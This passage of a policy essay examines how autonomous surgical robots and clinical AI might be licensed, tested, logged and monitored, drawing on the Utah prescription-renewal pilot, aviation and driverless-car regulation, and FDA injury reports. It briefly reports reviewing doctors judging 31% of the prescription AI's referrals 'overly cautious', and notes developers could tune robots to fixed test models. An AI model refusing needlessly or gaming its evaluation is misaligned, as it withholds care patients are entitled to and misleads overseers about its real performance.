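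Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a related scheme in the medical journal *JAMA* in April 2026. It covers AI agents that make decisions about care "without per-case clinician review", according to the article's opening, which Hodges (2026) reposted in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*. The three want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the Department of Health and Human Services, funded by developers' fees. The office's certification would bind the states.

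Bergman described the steps in an interview with Penn LDI. The AI must score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US Medical Licensing Examination and on any relevant specialty examinations. It then treats a set number of patients while clinicians review its cases. If it does well, it gets a licence for defined tasks in that setting, and the office renews the licence every year or two. At a rural clinic that has lost its doctors, the AI might take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe.

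A pass mark set at the doctors' median score is stricter than the pass mark for doctors themselves, since many of them scored below the median. Surgery would have no median to use, because American examiners don't normally watch candidates operate. Somebody would first have to give the robot's test to a representative group of surgeons.

The word "residency" is also misleading. A human resident improves during training, but a robot whose software stays fixed learns nothing from its supervised operations, so its residency is a clinical trial. If the software does learn, the version that finishes the residency differs from the one that passed the examination. The board would have to license a particular version and decide which updates require another test.

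### What a surgical examination would need

Written questions could test a robot's software on the anatomy of the bile ducts, but not whether the robot can operate on them. A practical examination for a gallbladder robot would need to include at least anatomy of graded difficulty, bleeding, and cases in which the right decision is to stop.

**Graded anatomy.** Examiners could begin with a model that has a long, easily seen cystic duct. Harder models would have a short duct, a duct running alongside the common bile duct, or an extra duct from the liver, each with increasing inflammation. Examiners should score each combination separately, because a high overall success rate can hide failures on the hardest anatomy. If 2% of patients have that anatomy and the robot cuts the wrong duct in 10% of them, its overall success rate would be 99.8%, assuming it made no mistakes on anyone else. It would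 still injure 0.2% of all patients, about the rate of serious injury that the Medicare study found in keyhole surgery.

The robot would have to complete about 300 attempts at a combination without failing for examiners to rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence. Twenty combinations would take 6,000 attempts. Ten copies of the robot, each working 20 hours a day and taking an hour per attempt, could finish in 30 days. No surgeon could take a test like that. But the models would have to be realistic, and examiners would need to repeat some tests in live animals, because simulator results can be misleading, as they were in the Seoul rabbit study.

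**Bleeding.** Examiners could open a small artery in an anaesthetised animal, or in a model with fluid pumped through its vessels, at a moment the developer doesn't know beforehand. They would record how soon the robot stopped cutting, how much blood was lost, and whether it placed clips where it couldn't see. Surgeons have injured bile ducts by clipping blindly into pooled blood. The SRT-H experiment used red dye, which tested whether the robot could work with stained images but not whether it could control bleeding.

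**Stopping and handing over.** Some models should be impossible for the robot to finish safely, so that it passes only by stopping. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 patients have anatomy beyond the robot's ability. If it recognises 95% of them, it misses two or three. If every missed case led to a bile duct injury, the injury rate from these cases alone would be 0.25%, close to the 0.3% assumed for surgeons. Suppose it also stops unnecessarily in 10% of the other 950 patients. The surgeon would take over about 143 times, two-thirds of them needlessly. Surgeons who got used to false alarms might respond more slowly to a real one.

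Stopping can also be dangerous. A robot that freezes with its instrument away from a bleeding artery is less safe than one that keeps pressing on the artery until the surgeon is ready to take over. Examiners would therefore have to define a safe stop for each step of the operation. They should also test the handover with surgeons who have watched the robot work uneventfully for an hour, since a surgeon expecting a failure would react unusually fast.

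The robot should take the test both alone and with a supervisor. Emanuel expects that as AI systems become more accurate, human oversight will make some of them perform worse (Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*). A surgeon who wrongly overrules the robot could injure the patient, and a test of the robot alone would not reveal that risk.

### Whether passing predicts safe operating

Examinations work for people partly because human abilities tend to occur together. Someone who can explain how to manage a bile duct injury has usually also spent years with patients. Software can give the same explanation without that experience, so the same score may be weaker evidence of how it will behave.

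*From knowledge to judgment*, a July 2026 paper, analysed how AI models performed on China's nurse licensing examination. By 2025, the leading models had scored above the approximate pass mark. The paper classed 43% of the best models' errors as failures of clinical reasoning and 27% as errors in setting priorities, and warned against treating the scores as evidence that the models were ready to care for patients. The warning is sensible, but a breakdown of wrong answers can't show how the models would perform on a ward. Newer models may also make fewer of these errors.

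Developers can also train a robot for a test far more intensively than a person can prepare for one. If the examiners always used the same 20 models of a gallbladder, a company could tune its robot to those 20 and learn little about how it would perform on the next patient. Examiners would have to keep some models secret and replace them regularly.

Supporters of licensing reasonably reply that the examination is only the first step, and that a supervised period and local checks could catch what it missed. Bergman illustrates the need for local checks with the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns hospitals of a dangerous reaction to infection. Good results reported by the vendor didn't guarantee good results in a hospital's own patients. A surgical examination would also test the machine's ability to operate, rather than its knowledge of surgery as a written examination does.

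Regulators would still need to choose a pass mark. In *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI asks whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for software that detects sepsis, and says "We don't know the answer". For surgery, regulators could at least use surgeons' own injury rates as the pass mark, given a large enough trial.

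### When every copy has the same fault

Joshua Sharfstein, a former senior FDA official, argues against treating AI agents as clinicians on the grounds that a single agent can affect more people in one day than any clinician can (reported in Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?*, 2026). Morrell and colleagues consider this reach an advantage because it lets more patients get care. A surgical robot can operate on only one patient at a time, but thousands of robots could run the same software.

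Suppose 100 hospitals each use the robot for ten operations a week, and an update raises its rate of serious injury from 0.3% to 2%. Total injuries would rise from about three a week to 20. But each hospital would see only one injury every five weeks on average, and might attribute it to bad luck. A licensing board could notice the change within a week or two, but only if hospitals reported injuries promptly and somebody added them up.

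Many surgeons can make the same mistake too, as they did with the bile duct illusion and with minimally invasive surgery for cervical cancer. Correcting such mistakes can take years of publications and retraining, but a company could correct every copy of a robot in days, and a regulator could stop them all with one order.

Aviation has long dealt with identical machines. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for an aircraft's design and an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft. Pilots of a large jet need a qualification for that type, and the airline needs its own certificate to operate. The equivalents for a surgical robot would be approval of the design, inspection of each machine, a qualification for the supervising surgeon and permission for the hospital to use the robot. This division is clearer than a single licence for a "robotic surgeon" because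 it includes the people who work with the machine.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how such a system can fail. Its software could push the nose down repeatedly because of a false reading from one sensor. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's employees, and Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Regulators grounded the fleet only after the second, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months.

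Aircraft designers must also show that a failure likely to destroy an airliner is extremely improbable, conventionally around one in a billion per flight hour. Nobody could confirm this by flying test aircraft, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts and the chance that their backups fail too. They can do the same for a surgical robot's motors and brakes, but they have no comparable way to calculate how often a trained model will mistake one duct for another. Regulators would depend much more on tests and trials to assess the model.

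### Who would hold the licence, and who would judge it

Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) responded to Bressman and colleagues' article in an accompanying editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*. They called the idea a "clever thought experiment" but doubted that it was complete. They asked who would take responsibility for the AI's decisions and the harm they caused, and questioned whether anyone could develop the expertise to license AI as medical boards license doctors.

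A licence can at least specify who is liable. Under Bressman and colleagues' scheme, the supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for higher-risk functions, and developers would become liable as lower-risk functions gained autonomy. This doesn't fit surgery well, because a level 4 robot would be both high-risk and highly autonomous. The supervising surgeon could be liable for a decision the robot made too quickly for the surgeon to stop.

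The American Medical Association's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* announces a policy that AI can't be licensed as a physician. Sharfstein similarly calls an AI agent "a technology product sold for profit", and wants independent checks on companies' claims. Both objections are stronger against giving the machine a professional title, which might make patients trust it too much, than against borrowing the useful parts of licensing, such as a limited scope, repeated tests and the power to suspend.

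Lack of expertise is a more practical problem. Morrell and colleagues were unsure whether state medical boards would be willing or able to oversee doctors who supervise AI. The boards already discipline doctors at very different rates, and few have staff who could investigate a fault in a robot's vision software. Landi (2026) reports in *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* that the Federation of State Medical Boards has nevertheless asked for tighter oversight of AI that delivers medical services. Its recommendations depend on state boards adopting them.

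A strong argument for Bergman's version is that a single federal office could hire engineers, instead of each of the 50 states hiring its own. He would have the office draw on the ACGME, the specialty boards and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, to set the tests. A surgical panel would need surgeons who know which mistakes are dangerous and engineers who know how software fails. The panel would also add to the cost of approval. Yang and colleagues cite a survey in which bringing a device to market cost an average of about $31 million with 510(k) clearance and $94 million with premarket approval.

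### Utah's experiment and the licensing bills

Utah has gone furthest in letting AI do work that normally requires a licence. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can make "mitigation agreements" that waive state rules for a company while officials watch the results. In January 2026 it launched a pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law doesn't technically allow this, but the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

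The AI can renew prescriptions for 191 common drugs, but it can't renew controlled substances or issue new prescriptions. At first, a doctor must authorise every request. Accounts differ on when this ends. Healthesystems describes a first phase of 250 patients, then a second in which doctors review renewals for the next 1,000 patients after the AI has issued them. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes checks on the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then on a random sample of about 10%.

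Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the recommendations. This figure could not have been lower than 91%, because only the disagreements got a second review. The doctors worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. The doctors considered 31% of the AI's referrals to a doctor "overly cautious".

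In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board called on the state to suspend the pilot, saying it had learned of the arrangement only after the system was live. State officials replied that a doctor was still approving every renewal, and later formed a joint working group with the board. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, but also no robust evidence of benefit. The pilot was still in its first phase in November, according to Tanner.

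Utah has approved more pilots. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that one, from Nolla Health, lets AI write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of review by doctors.

Gradually removing supervision would suit surgery, but 250 cases would be too few to show that a robot is as safe as a surgeon. A robot that completed 250 gallbladder removals without a serious bile duct injury could still have a true injury rate of 1.2%, four times the rate assumed for surgeons. A doctor can also cancel a bad prescription renewal before the patient takes a pill, whereas a supervising surgeon may have a second or less to intervene.

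Utah's draft law for 2027, posted on 24 November, would replace one-off agreements with general rules. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes three classes: assistive AI, which takes no clinical action until a clinician decides; directive AI, which acts before a clinician's review but under an approved protocol; and integrated autonomous AI, which diagnoses, treats or prescribes "without meaningful review". A review is meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the output for that patient before it reaches the patient. If the law covered surgical robots, merely watching the robot cut would probably not count as meaningful review, which seems right because the surgeon would not have checked the robot's decision in advance.

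A model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, would license companies to provide clinical services through AI, including AI that treats patients without supervision. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), a new company would get a two-year provisional licence, and a full one once its AI performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state didn't decide within 90 days, the company would get the provisional licence automatically on its own sworn statement. For a surgical robot this would be reckless, because an understaffed office could license an unsafe machine by missing the deadline. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions in 2026, and neither passed.

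US Representative David Schweikert's Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would let AI qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the FDA approved it. ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) reported that the bill was referred to a House committee that January. Requiring both state and FDA permission is similar to what Yang and colleagues suggested, but the bill would not license a robot to operate.

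### Staged permits for driverless cars

California's rules for driverless cars are closer to what a surgical robot would need, because a car's mistakes can also injure someone within a second. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and use by the public. Companies that test cars must also report how often the automated system disengages or the driver takes over.

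In October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car from the company Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise had left the dragging out of a report to federal regulators, and later admitted that the report was false.

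Pulling over after a crash is normally safe for a car, but it was dangerous here because the software didn't recognise that a person was underneath. A surgical robot that withdrew its instruments whenever it detected a fault could do similar harm if one was holding an artery closed. Examiners would need to test the robot's emergency responses as thoroughly as its normal work.

The suspension also shows that a regulator can stop a whole fleet without proving that any individual was to blame. But the regulator needed an honest account of what happened, and the company had a strong reason not to give one. Surgical permits would have the same weakness if only the manufacturer could read the robot's records.

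Yang and colleagues also point out that medical robots, unlike cars, face a "practically limitless" range of medical tasks and risks. Removing a gallbladder and repairing a heart valve have less in common than driving in two different cities. Licensing robots separately for each operation would be slower but safer than granting a general licence.

### The ARC and CRAB-H proposals

Wybe Labs, a company that develops governance tools for autonomous systems, has proposed a detailed scheme for robots in care homes and hospitals. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, call for three checks. The first tests whether the AI model stays within physical safety limits. In the second, called CRAB, independent reviewers test the whole robot. The third, called LEA, authorises one robot to do one type of task at one site, much as a hospital grants privileges to a surgeon.

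This separates what a robot can do from what it may do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes a similar distinction for software agents and suggests that an independent body issue certificates stating how autonomously an agent behaves. A hospital could use the distinction to keep a capable robot under close supervision until the surgeons there had learned to work with it.

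ARC has its own scale of autonomy, from A0 (teleoperated) to A5 (open autonomy). It limits clinical actions on the body to A1, where the robot is "at most an instrument under continuous supervision". A hospital that followed this rule could hardly use the bone-milling TSolution One. Eide and Holt support the limit with a study of older people's perceptions of social robots, which is poor evidence about surgery.

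Other rules also suit care homes better than operating rooms. A robot would automatically lose its authorisation after any injury that needs treatment. Even good surgeons cause such injuries, so a robot safer than all of them would still lose its authorisation eventually. To earn more autonomy in an institution such as a care home, a robot would need at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, which allows one in the minimum 400 hours. A robot that just met this standard could still have a true intervention rate almost five times the limit. Eide and Holt acknowledge that these thresholds are proposals without empirical validation.

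*CRAB-H* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a companion paper, bases certification on the requirements of each task. In its example of moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair, a robot fails because it is poor at detecting a fall, even though it controls force and positions the patient well. Good scores on other skills can't make up for a dangerous weakness. A surgical examination should adopt this rule, so that neat stitching couldn't compensate for failing to notice a bleeding artery.

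CRAB-H also requires at least three evaluators for safety-critical skills. If they can't agree closely enough on how to score a skill, the robot gets no certificate for it and a person must supervise that part of the work. Evaluators might often disagree this much about surgical judgement, since supervisors and residents already rate the same operations differently. The minimum number of trials is too small for surgery, though. Eide and Holt point out that 20 transfers without a failure is still consistent with a failure rate of about 14%.

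They compare CRAB to aircraft certification, which they describe as independent of the manufacturer and not valid indefinitely. But aircraft certification isn't fully independent, as the delegation to Boeing shows, and a type certificate normally has no expiry date. They derived the skills to be tested from their own accident analysis, which isn't yet public. They also disclose as a competing interest that Wybe Labs could profit if regulators or hospitals adopted its scheme. A regulator could still use the task-by-task approach, but people with no stake in the company should choose the tests and set the pass marks.

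## Recording and monitoring what the machine does

A hospital or regulator can withdraw a robot's permission to operate only if it finds out what the robot has done. *Computer vision in surgery* points out that in human surgery, the main account is usually the note the surgeon dictates afterwards. That note can be wrong even when the surgeon is honest, because a surgeon who mistook the common bile duct for the cystic duct would record cutting the cystic duct.

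A robot can keep a much more detailed record than a surgeon can, but software that misidentifies a duct will also log the wrong name. Investigators therefore need an audit trail that includes the raw evidence as well as the software's interpretation of it.

### A record of one operation

For a robot that removes gallbladders, a useful audit trail would contain at least these items.

| What to record | What investigators could check with it |
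|---|---|
| Unedited video from every camera | Which structure the robot cut, and how clearly it was visible |
| Instrument positions and forces | Whether the robot moved as commanded, or pulled too hard |
| Software version and settings | Whether other hospitals' robots have the same fault |
| The chosen step, the alternatives and the software's confidence in each | Whether the robot misread the anatomy or moved badly |
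| Alarms, including silenced ones | Whether anyone had a warning |
| Human commands and handovers | Who was in control, and how long they had to act |

The video and all other data have to be timed by the same clock. If the video lagged half a second behind the other data, investigators might conclude that the surgeon pressed stop before a cut when the surgeon actually pressed it just after.

The record also has to reveal tampering. One method is to give each entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. Altering an entry would change every later code, so an outsider with a copy of the last code could detect the alteration.

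### Reconstructing a cut duct

Suppose a level 4 robot cuts a patient's common bile duct, and the audit trail contains these entries.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 10:41:07.0 | Software version 3.2 labels a tube "cystic duct", with 94% confidence |
| 10:41:40.0 | Left arm pulls harder on the gallbladder; force rises from 2 to 5 newtons |
| 10:41:52.0 | Confidence falls to 71%; the alarm sounds only below 70% |
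| 10:42:09.0 | Software selects "cut cystic duct" |
| 10:42:11.0 | Scissors start to close |
| 10:42:11.3 | Scissors finish closing |
| 10:42:11.4 | Supervising surgeon presses stop |
| 10:42:15.0 | Supervising surgeon takes control |

Independent surgeons would watch the video and confirm that the robot cut the wrong tube. Judging by the force readings, the robot may have pulled the gallbladder hard enough to draw the common bile duct into line with the cystic duct, so that the two looked like one tube. The software's confidence fell, but not quite enough to set off the alarm. The surgeon reacted 0.4 seconds after the scissors began to move, which is fast, but the cut took only 0.3 seconds. The maker could respond by limiting the force, making the alarm more sensitive, or having the robot pause before every cut.

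Investigators could also run the recorded images and readings through version 3.2 again. If it made the same mistake, they could change one thing at a time, such as the lighting or the angle of the duct, to find out what the label depended on.

The log still wouldn't show why the model had learned to choose that way. A learned model's choices come from millions or billions of numbers set during training, and no line of code contains the reason. The confidence figure is also an output of the model, and a model that reports 94% confidence might be wrong one time in five. The SRT-H robot describes each step in words before moving, which would make its log easier to read, but the description doesn't include the reason for the movement.

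The record has other gaps. It shows when the surgeon pressed stop, but not whether the surgeon had understood the danger earlier and hesitated. It also ends with the operation, so investigators would need the patient's later medical records to find a leak or a narrowed duct.

### Recorders in operating rooms

Some hospitals already record their surgical teams with the OR Black Box, a system of cameras, microphones and other sensors that the surgeon Teodor Grantcharov developed in Toronto. *Surgical Data Science* (2020) reports that it has been in use in Canada since 2014, in Europe since 2017 and in the United States since 2019. Grantcharov told Healthcare Purchasing News (*Black boxes landing in operating rooms*) that, unlike an aircraft's black box, it is meant more for finding what might cause accidents than for replaying them.

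*First-year Analysis of the Operating Room Black Box Study* (Jung, Jüni and colleagues, 2020) covers 132 planned keyhole operations recorded at one hospital. Expert analysts found a median of 20 errors, eight events and 138 distracting sounds per operation. Most of the errors must have been minor, since planned keyhole surgery usually goes well. An ordinary operation note would mention few of them, so a robot with a complete audit trail could easily look worse than a surgeon whose small mistakes nobody had counted.

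The evidence that recorders make surgery safer is weak. *Enhancing Surgical Safety and Efficiency* (Siegel, Rotärmel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 studies, all about the OR Black Box, whose founder co-authored 13 of them. Many of the studies were small, and staff may have behaved better because they knew about the cameras. One study of 4,581 operations linked closer adherence to a safety checklist with better patient outcomes. This supports using checklists and shows that a recorder can measure their use, but it doesn't show that recording itself helped patients.

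In *Why every operating room needs a black box*, published by the Association of American Medical Colleges, a Stanford surgeon describes a patient whose heart stopped during weight-loss surgery. The operating-room recording let the team check who had called for help, when it arrived and how long the rescue took. It didn't establish why her heart had stopped. In another operation, a needle seemed to be missing, and the recording showed that nurses on two shifts had both counted the same packet.

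These recorders capture the room, but not the decisions a robot's software makes. Combining the two kinds of record would take some engineering because, according to *Surgical Data Science*, the equipment in connected operating rooms often shares only pictures.

### Data logs in robots

Surgical robots already generate much of the data needed to monitor them. DiMaio and Hasser's *The da Vinci Research Interface* describes a live stream of data on the robot's arm movements and the surgeon's use of buttons and pedals, which the da Vinci's maker, Intuitive, offers to research partners. Intuitive also made a recorder, the dVLogger, that captures video and movement together, but a researcher quoted in Health Data Management's *USC Keck tests data recorder to measure robotic surgery performance* said it was a research tool and not for sale. In *Validation of objective performance metrics via an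 intelligent medical network*, Yanazume and Togami collected logs from cancer operations through the network system of a Japanese robot, the hinotori.

Makers and researchers mostly use such data to measure surgeons. *Evaluation of Objective Performance Indicators to Measure Skill* (Voien, Yee and Jackson, 2026) calculates indicators of skill from instrument use and movement. All three authors work for Intuitive. An autonomous robot's log would also have to record the software's decisions.

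Researchers in other areas of robotics have proposed recorders that do this. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) calls for every robot to carry an "ethical black box" that stores the robot's sensor data, its motor commands and its AI's high-level decisions. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) offers a draft standard for one. The design in *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (2022) has its own power supply, so it should keep working if the robot fails, and it only reads the robot's data traffic, so it shouldn't cause a failure itself.

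Aircraft recorders typically keep the last 17 to 25 hours and overwrite the rest. This works because people usually learn of a crash right away. A narrowing of the bile duct can take months or years to appear after surgery, so a surgical recorder would have to save every operation.

### The EU's logging rules

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Makers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by biometric features such as their faces, so the maker of a surgical robot would have to work out what to record. Six months is too short for surgery, since a patient may discover an injury later than that.

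This duty starts in August 2028, like the Act's other duties for medical devices. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments setting that date took effect in July 2026. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* reports that the final compromise rejected the industry's request to follow only the medical device rules, so makers will have to follow both those rules and the Act.

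### Who can see the records

The hospital usually holds the video of an operation, and the robot's maker may hold the detailed logs. Intuitive lets surgeons and hospital staff view and export data on how they use the da Vinci, but this data is far from a full log of an operation. In *SurgTrak*, White, Kowalewski and colleagues built their own motion tracker for the da Vinci because only a few research centres could get the robot's instrument data.

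Who can get a complete copy of a robot's technical log matters more than who formally owns it. A maker that controls the only copy can investigate its own product and decide what to tell everyone else. US law gives patients a right to their medical records, but it is less clear whether that right covers the log.

Staff have reason to worry about recordings too. *Computer vision in surgery* cites a survey in which surgeons recorded fewer than 40% of their operations but wanted to record up to 80%. They blamed hospital policies, legal worries and a lack of equipment. Stanford blurs faces, distorts voices, deletes recordings after 30 days and promises not to use them for personnel decisions. These measures probably make staff more willing to accept cameras, but deleting the recordings would destroy evidence an injured patient might need. A hospital could keep the robot's log and the video from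 inside the patient for years, and delete audio and video of the room much sooner.

It isn't settled whether American courts could obtain the recordings. The Stanford surgeon believes that federal law protects them because they are part of a quality-improvement programme, and knows of no lawsuit in which anyone has asked for them. A 2005 federal law protects material that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations, but not medical records or other original records. Hospitals would probably find it harder to withhold a robot's log, which the machine produces in every operation, than a committee's discussion of it. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a November 2026 review, warns that without audit trails that work across systems, it may be practically impossible to establish what caused an injury.

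### Injury reports to the FDA

For devices already in use, the FDA relies heavily on reports of harm. Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the maker, but usually need to report serious injuries only to the maker. Surgeons and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

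The maker writes many of the reports about its own product. It often knows the device best and may be the only party with the logs, but it also has the most to lose if the device was at fault.

*Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a July 2026 review, describes an analysis of 10,624 reports about surgical robots from 2000 to 2013 in MAUDE, the US Food and Drug Administration's database of medical device problems. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. MAUDE doesn't count operations, so the researchers estimated the total at about 1.75 million. From 2007 onwards, the reported rate of injury or death was about 83 per 100,000 operations.

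This rate is suspiciously low. The Medicare study of gallbladder removal found serious bile duct injuries in 0.7% of robotic operations, or 700 per 100,000. That one kind of injury in one operation was more than eight times as common as all reported injuries and deaths in robotic surgery combined. The comparison is rough because the studies cover different patients and years. Hospitals may also see a cut duct as the surgeon's mistake and not report it as a device problem. That distinction would no longer apply to an autonomous robot, because a bad decision by the robot is a device problem even if every part works.

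Even finding the relevant reports takes effort. For *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, researchers started with 8,364 reports on a broad class of orthopaedic devices and searched the text for hip replacements, which left 587. They then removed duplicates, unrelated reports and those with too little information.

### The TruDi reports

*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation republished by Tuoi Tre News, shows how hard such reports are to interpret. It centres on the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Although TruDi isn't a robot, a surgeon who trusts a wrong position on its screen can cut or puncture the wrong place.

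In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to TruDi, which had been on the market for about three years. By then the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. The FDA has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the reports allege that TruDi showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. One surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

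The same surgeon operated on both stroke patients and had received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent by 2024. Both patients sued. One alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology, and that the surgeon had warned the company about unresolved problems. Reuters couldn't confirm the warning.

Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed TruDi. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong. It sees no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused any injury.

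Integra is right about what a report can prove, but that doesn't show TruDi is safe. Reports rose from about three a year to roughly 25. The rate of reports per operation might not have changed if surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, but it more than quadrupled if they used it only twice as often. Lawsuits and publicity can also prompt more reports, and the FDA sometimes receives several about one incident. To find out whether adding AI made TruDi more dangerous, investigators would need the number of operations before and after the change, and logs of the instrument's displayed and true positions. Some of the evidence in the lawsuits is under a protective order, so Reuters couldn't review it.

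The wider figures have the same limits. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of 1,357 AI products, and at least 115 of them mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic said it had reviewed all 16, that the device had missed only one, and that no patient was harmed. It wouldn't fully explain each case, so outsiders can't check its account.

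Recalls are somewhat better evidence, because someone has identified a problem. Reuters cites research linking 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, 43% of them within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. The FDA has fewer staff to investigate problems. One unit lost about 15 of its 40 AI scientists in 2025, according to current and former employees. The government says that its standards haven't changed and that it is still recruiting.

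### Cumulative-sum monitoring

Hospitals don't have to wait for someone to notice a pattern. In cumulative-sum monitoring, which comes from factory quality control, they update a score after every operation. They choose an acceptable complication rate, say 5%, and an unacceptable one, say 10%. Each result then changes the score according to how much better the unacceptable rate explains it:

- after a complication, the score rises by ln(0.10 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 0.69;
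- after an operation without one, it falls by ln(0.95 ÷ 0.90) ≈ 0.054.

The score starts at zero and can't go below it, so years of good results can't offset later complications. If each complication adds 0.69 and the alarm is set at 3, it takes five in a row to trigger the alarm from zero (5 × 0.69 = 3.45).

Complications needn't be consecutive to set off the alarm. After three, the score is about 2.1. Twenty operations without a complication lower it to 1.0, and three more complications then raise it to 3.1, which sets off the alarm. By then the hospital has had six complications in 26 operations, when it would expect one or two.

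If the true rate doubles to 10%, the alarm sounds after about 110 operations on average. If the rate stays at 5%, a false alarm still occurs about every 1,300 operations. Raising the alarm level would reduce false alarms but delay detection.

Pooling data from many robots makes detection much faster. In the earlier example, 100 hospitals each do ten operations a week with the same software. If they pooled their data and kept the alarm level at 3, they would have a false alarm about every nine days, so they need a higher level. The table gives approximate averages.

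| Acceptable rate | Data from | Alarm at | Time to detect a doubled rate | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (all complications) | One hospital | 3 | 11 weeks | 2.4 years |
| 5% (all complications) | 100 hospitals | 7.5 | 2 working days | 2.6 years |
| 0.3% (serious bile duct injury) | One hospital | 3 | Almost 4 years | 44 years |
| 0.3% (serious bile duct injury) | 100 hospitals | 5 | 4 weeks | 3.8 years |

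A single hospital's monitoring is almost useless for serious bile duct injuries, because the maker would probably have replaced the software several times before that monitoring raised an alarm. Pooling data across hospitals reduces the delay to about a month, plus the time it takes for injuries to appear and for hospitals to report them.

Hospitals could get an earlier warning by also monitoring how often surgeons take over from the robot, since they would know this the same day. But a falling rate wouldn't necessarily be good news, because surgeons might have stopped paying attention.

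Pooled data can also hide a local problem. If one hospital's robot had a badly aligned camera, its complications would hardly affect the total for 100 hospitals. Each hospital therefore needs its own score as well, and a new one for each software version. The scores should allow for how ill the patients are, or a hospital that accepted more difficult cases would set off alarms without doing anything wrong.

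An alarm shows only that complications have probably become more common. Investigators could then compare the audit trails of the affected operations and check whether, for example, the robot had pulled too hard in most of them.

### Registries

Pooled monitoring needs a registry, a database that records every operation of a certain kind and how the patient fared. The FDA has urged universities, professional societies and makers to set up registries for robotic surgery, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA warns over use of robotically assisted surgical devices*. In *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, Angus, Khera and colleagues call for a nationally representative data system to study how medical AI affects health. They note that most current standards for AI focus on safety or compliance rather than on whether patients do better.

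A registry can mislead if hospitals choose which operations to enter. They should register each operation before it starts, so that nobody can leave out a patient who does badly, and follow every patient long enough to find late injuries. The registry should also record the software version and whether the surgeon took over. With a registry like this for sinus surgery, researchers could have compared TruDi's injury rates before and after Acclarent added AI.

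## Whether the surgeon, the hospital or the maker answers for harm

An audit trail can show that a robot cut the wrong duct, but not who should answer for the injury. At present, the surgeon usually does. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, in *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery*, note that courts have rarely ruled on surgical AI, but that surgeons generally accept final responsibility as "captain of the ship". In cases involving older tools, judges have held doctors liable for relying on mistaken guidelines or diagnostic software, because a doctor must check critical information independently.

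Holding the surgeon responsible is fair when the surgeon controls the instruments. When a robot acts alone, it is fair only if the surgeon can notice a mistake and stop it. Nearly all the patients Wu and colleagues interviewed wanted the surgeon to have a high level of control over every part of the operation. But one woman worried that a computer glitch might come "too late for the surgeon to correct", and research on supervision suggests she was right to worry.

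### Watching a machine that rarely fails

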